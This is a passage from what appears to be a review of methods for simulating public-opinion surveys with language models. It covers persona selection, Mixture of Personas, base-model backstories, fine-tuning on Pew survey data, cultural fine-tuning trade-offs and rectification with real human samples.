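Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*, chose personas by their answers to a personality test. They collected posts by real people on Reddit, Twitter and blogs and had a language model summarise each author as a short persona, which gave them more than 160,000. They then narrowed these down:

1. A model took the Big Five personality test as each persona.
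2. For each persona, software estimated how common its pattern of answers was among a million real test-takers and how common it was among the personas. It divided the first figure by the second and kept the 70 percent of personas with the highest ratios.
3. It paired the remaining personas with real test-takers in the way that made their answers most alike overall, then sampled 5,000 personas, favouring those with the closest matches.

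The ratio for a pattern of answers is the share of people it describes divided by the share of personas it describes. A pattern that describes 10 percent of people and 5 percent of personas has a ratio of 2, while one that describes 20 percent of people and 40 percent of personas has a ratio of 0.5. Step two therefore tries to undo the weight w that prolific writers have in found text. But an author needed at least six suitable posts to enter the pool, so people who never post are still missing.

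Across three models, the average error on the personality test was 0.263 for a random selection from the pool and 0.186 for the matched selection, a drop of 29 percent. On three questionnaires not used in the matching, the error fell only 5 percent, from 0.239 to 0.226. The best existing set of personas had an error of 0.337 on those questionnaires, so most of the improvement over that set came from starting with real people's writing.

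One likely reason is that the algorithm uses only the model's answers, so it can compensate for the model's mistakes by choosing the wrong mix of personas. If a model plays everyone as too outgoing, adding extra shy personas corrects the overall level of outgoingness. A question about church attendance then goes to a sample with too many shy people.

Mixture of Personas, a method by Bui, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Personas Language Models for Population Simulation*, learns how often to use each persona and also shows the model real examples. The probability of a response y to a task x, such as reviewing a particular film, is

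p(y | x) = Σₖ πₖ Σⱼ Ωₖⱼ p(y | gₖ, eⱼ, x)

Here gₖ is one of 100 personas and eⱼ is one of 1,000 real texts from the target population. The weight πₖ is the probability of using persona k, and Ωₖⱼ is the probability of showing example j alongside it. A small network learns both sets of weights by maximizing the probability of the real texts, while the language model stays the same. In effect, π replaces the model's own mix of speakers with one fitted to data, and the examples show the model how those speakers write.

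Bui and colleagues tested this on news articles and on restaurant and film reviews. On average, the distance between simulated and real text was 58.8 percent lower than with the best competing method. Without the examples, the distance for news articles rose from 0.95 to 3.69, slightly worse than the 3.54 from a simple prompt, so learning the right mix of personas did not help by itself.

The method needs text from the target population, which is easy to get for people who write film reviews. A pollster would need answers from people who don't write anything online, and Bui and colleagues didn't test the method on surveys.

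### Life stories from base models

Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024) replaced short profiles with life stories in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*. They prompted base models with "Tell me about yourself" and collected about 10,000 first-person answers. In one, a person in their sixties remembers going to school hungry and having a mother who spent the child's whole allowance on roses.

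Such stories often leave out the narrator's age or income, so the researchers had the model answer demographic questions several times as each story's narrator, which gave a probability for every trait. To score a story's fit with a real survey respondent, they multiplied the probabilities of that respondent's traits. If a narrator is 80 percent likely to be over 65 and 50 percent likely to have a degree, the score for a graduate over 65 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. They matched each respondent to the story with the highest score, and the model answered Pew questions with that story and the respondent's traits in its prompt.

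The table shows the distance between simulated and real answers on three Pew surveys, with partial credit for near misses.

| | Food and medicine | Politics | AI and human enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, better of two plain profiles | 0.238 | 0.348 | 0.296 |
| Llama-3-70B, matched life stories | 0.227 | 0.313 | 0.288 |
| Mixtral-8x22B, better of two plain profiles | 0.260 | 0.359 | 0.237 |
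| Mixtral-8x22B, matched life stories | 0.247 | 0.392 | 0.320 |
| Two halves of the human sample | 0.057 | 0.091 | 0.081 |

With Llama, life stories reduced the distance by 3 to 10 percent. With Mixtral, they increased it on two of the three surveys. The abstract's figure of up to 18 percent improvement corresponds to a comparison between carefully matched stories and randomly assigned ones. With Llama on the first survey, randomly assigned stories scored 0.270, which was worse than a plain profile with no story.

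Llama's error also rose with age, from 0.200 for people under 50 to 0.303 for those 65 and over. It is a base model, so post-training can't be the cause. This pattern would appear if older people wrote less online, but the paper didn't test that explanation.

Matching makes the narrators' demographic traits more realistic, but the rest of their stories still comes from the population the model learned in training. When Li and colleagues had models write biographies, the simulated public shifted to the political left. Base models should at least avoid whatever part of that shift comes from post-training. Tandem models similarly use a base model to keep conversations varied. Moon and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models gave short, evasive answers when asked for a life story.

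Later work made the stories longer. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) replaced the single request with an interview. The model generates each answer with all its earlier answers in context, which keeps the narrator consistent. A second model then reviews the stories and discards poor ones, which could also narrow the range of people if it rejects stories about unusual lives as bad writing. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) reused this procedure for group experiments.

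### Training on survey answers

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained base models directly on poll results. Their dataset, SubPOP, has 3,229 training questions from Pew surveys, with the percentages giving each answer in 22 groups, such as Southerners or Republicans. For a question q and group g, training minimises the average of

D_KL(p_human(answer | q, g) ‖ p_model(answer | q, g))

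This is the same measure of mismatch that pretraining minimises, with survey respondents in place of the corpus.

The researchers then tested the models on Pew surveys left out of the training data and on the General Social Survey (GSS), which a different organisation runs.

| | Pew, before | Pew, after | GSS, before | GSS, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
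| Llama-2-13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.196 | 0.113 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.187 | 0.115 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |
| Equal share for every option | 0.178 | | 0.208 | |
| Another sample of people | 0.031 | | 0.033 | |

Training reduced the models' distance from the survey results by 32 to 42 percent, but the best model was still about three times as far from them as another human sample would be. Training on a quarter of the data produced about three-quarters of the gain. Suh and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that 25 times as much data would reduce Mistral's distance on the Pew questions to 0.07.

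*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) reports that training on one survey topic improved answers on nearly every other topic. The paper suggests that topics overlap, as religion and politics do, but learning how to answer a multiple-choice survey would have the same effect. Llama-2-7B may partly have learned this, since before this training its predictions were barely better than giving every option an equal share.

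Training also improved how the models simulated groups that weren't in the training data. Before this training, when Suh and colleagues changed the education level in the prompt, Llama-2-7B's answers didn't move closer to those of people with that level of education. After training on only two education groups, the model could also distinguish four others. For age groups that weren't in the training data, training closed about 45 percent of the gap between the model and a human sample, compared with 47 percent for the groups that were.

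Suh and colleagues leave open whether these gains last as opinions change. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026) trained models on SubPOP and tested them on two questions from later Pew surveys. The average answers were off by 45 and 33 percent, close to the 48 and 31 percent from prompting with demographic traits alone. Two questions are too few to settle the matter, and this team simulated individuals instead of estimating group percentages directly.

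Newer studies can separate these problems. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) keeps whole survey years out of the training data, while *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) has separate tests for new subjects, new countries and both together.

Training can restore variety too. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), four models trained on three surveys came within 10 percent of the human level on a measure of how often two members of a group give the same answer. This took about 3,000 human answers, and smaller training sets sometimes made the problem worse. But *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), which trained models on answers from 12 countries, concludes that survey training erases differences between cultures. Both findings can be true, since a model's answers could vary realistically within each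 country but in much the same way in every country.

### Fixing one country and damaging another

An approach that uses fewer resources is to train only on the groups that a model gets most wrong. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, tested this with a World Values Survey question in which people rate how important God is in their lives from 1 to 10. The average answer was 2.8 in China, 6.4 in Slovakia and 6.7 in the United States.

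The five personas that Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters, simulated worst were all American. Researchers trained the model on 1,180 answers that Americans fitting those personas had given to questions unrelated to religion. Its error on the question about God then fell for all five personas, by 16.8 percent on average.

The same training raised the error for Chinese personas by 50.2 percent on average, and 20 of the 23 got worse. Bielik's five worst personas were now all older Chinese people. Slovak personas improved by 10.4 percent, although the training data contained no Slovaks. Of the 12 American personas outside the training set, six improved and six got worse, and their error rose by 6.3 percent on average. Bielik's answers had apparently become more religious in general, which suited most Slovak personas but not all American ones. Across all the personas outside the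 training set, the average error showed no statistically significant change, because the gains and losses largely cancelled out.

Qwen3-4B, a smaller Chinese model, started out worst on Chinese personas. Training it on answers from five Chinese groups raised its average error on those groups by 13.9 percent. Czolgowski and Iyasele suspect that post-training had taught Qwen to give respectful answers about God, and that the new data couldn't undo this. They didn't test the base model, and Qwen's small size could also explain the failure.

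The training data may have contributed to both results. It included only the group's most common answer to each question, whereas SubPOP gives the full percentages. If 52 percent of a group choose 1 and the rest are spread across the scale, training only on "1" leaves out the answers of nearly half the group.

### Correcting the estimate with real answers

Rectification corrects the aggregate estimate without changing the model. The researcher asks a small random sample of people the question, has the model answer as those people, and measures how far the model's answers are from theirs.

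Suppose a researcher uses a model to simulate how 10,000 real people would answer a question, and 60 percent of the simulated answers are yes. The researcher then asks 100 of those people, and 50 percent answer yes. The simulated answers for the same 100 people were 58 percent yes, which is 8 points too high, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 60 − 8, or 52 percent.

The 100 people alone would have given an estimate of 50 percent. The extra 2 points come from the model's answers, which suggest that these 100 people were slightly less likely to say yes than the full 10,000. Whether that information is worth using depends on how well the model predicts individuals. The variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

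Var(ŷ) / N + Var(y − ŷ) / n

where ŷ is the model's answer, y is the person's answer, N is the number of simulated people and n is the number of real ones. Simulating more people shrinks only the first term. In this example, the 95 percent margin of error would be:

| | Margin of error | Number of human answers with the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| 100 human answers, no model | ±9.8 points | 100 |
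| Model matches 70% of individuals | ±10.7 points | 84 |
| Model matches 80% of individuals | ±8.7 points | 128 |
| Model matches 90% of individuals | ±6.1 points | 260 |

A model that matches 70 percent of individuals makes the estimate less precise than it would be without the model. In Shor and colleagues' tests on policy questions, the best models matched 72 percent.

To solve this, researchers use only part of the model's information by multiplying its answers by a number λ between 0 and 1, chosen to minimise the estimate's variance. The estimate in the example becomes 50 + λ(60 − 58), so λ = 1 gives 52 percent and λ = 0.3 gives 50.6 percent.

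Krsteski and colleagues tested rectification on the two later Pew questions and on a US health survey about what people had eaten. They used four models and compared four ways of producing simulated answers. Before correction, the average error ranged from 35 to 86 percent of the true value. With 100 human answers and the best λ, it ranged from 2.8 to 5.4 percent.

Most of that improvement came from the human answers. The average λ was between 0.05 and 0.3, so the method gave the model little weight. Adding the model made 100 human answers as informative as 101 to 107 on average, and 114 at best. With λ fixed at 1, adding the model made the 100 answers only as informative as 57 to 68.

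The correction also depends on the quality of the human sample. Krsteski and colleagues assume that the researcher picks people at random and that they all answer. If only people with strong views reply, rectification moves the estimate towards their views, however many profiles the model has.

A correction for the whole population can make the estimate for one group worse. If a model's estimate is 16 points too high for men and right for women, subtracting 8 points from everyone fixes the total but makes the estimate for women 8 points too low. Something like this happened in the health survey, where correction reduced the error for men from 13.9 to 8.7 percent but raised it for women from 4.6 to 7.3 percent. A researcher who needs accurate subgroup estimates has to survey enough real people in each group.

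Researchers with a fixed number of human answers have to decide how many to use for training the model and how many for correcting its results. They can't use the same answers for both, because a model looks more accurate than it is on answers it has already seen. Krsteski and colleagues divided 1,000 answers from the health survey in different ways. The error was lowest, at about 1.2 percent, when they used 200 for training and 800 for correction. Using 600 or more for training raised the error to about 3 percent, while precision improved by only about 1 percent. The best split could differ for other surveys, but this result goes against the common practice of using every human answer for training.

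### What the repairs suggest about the cause

Hu and colleagues' selection of people by personality improved the model's answers mainly on the test it was designed to match. If the wrong mix of people were the model's only fault, a better mix should have improved its answers on every subject. This suggests the mix isn't the whole explanation, though personality may be the wrong trait to match. Selecting people by how often they post about politics would more fairly test the theory that prolific writers distort the simulated public.

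SubPOP reduced errors in base models without changing their pretraining text. The models probably already contained some of the relevant information, such as how opinions differ by education, but a plain prompt didn't bring it out. Telling a model about an experiment's design, or adding relevant traits to limit user drift, can also help without retraining. Some of the error therefore comes from how researchers get answers from a model. The rest could come from gaps in the corpus or too little training on surveys, but the current results aren't enough to distinguish the two.

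Rectification doesn't help identify the cause of an error, because subtracting the error works equally well whether it came from the corpus, post-training or the prompt. Changing the corpus would reveal more. Developers could use surveys to estimate how much more some people write than others, give prolific writers' text less weight, and pretrain a model from scratch. If its answers came closer to the public's on questions that weren't used to set the weights, that would be strong evidence that the original mix of authors had caused part of the error.
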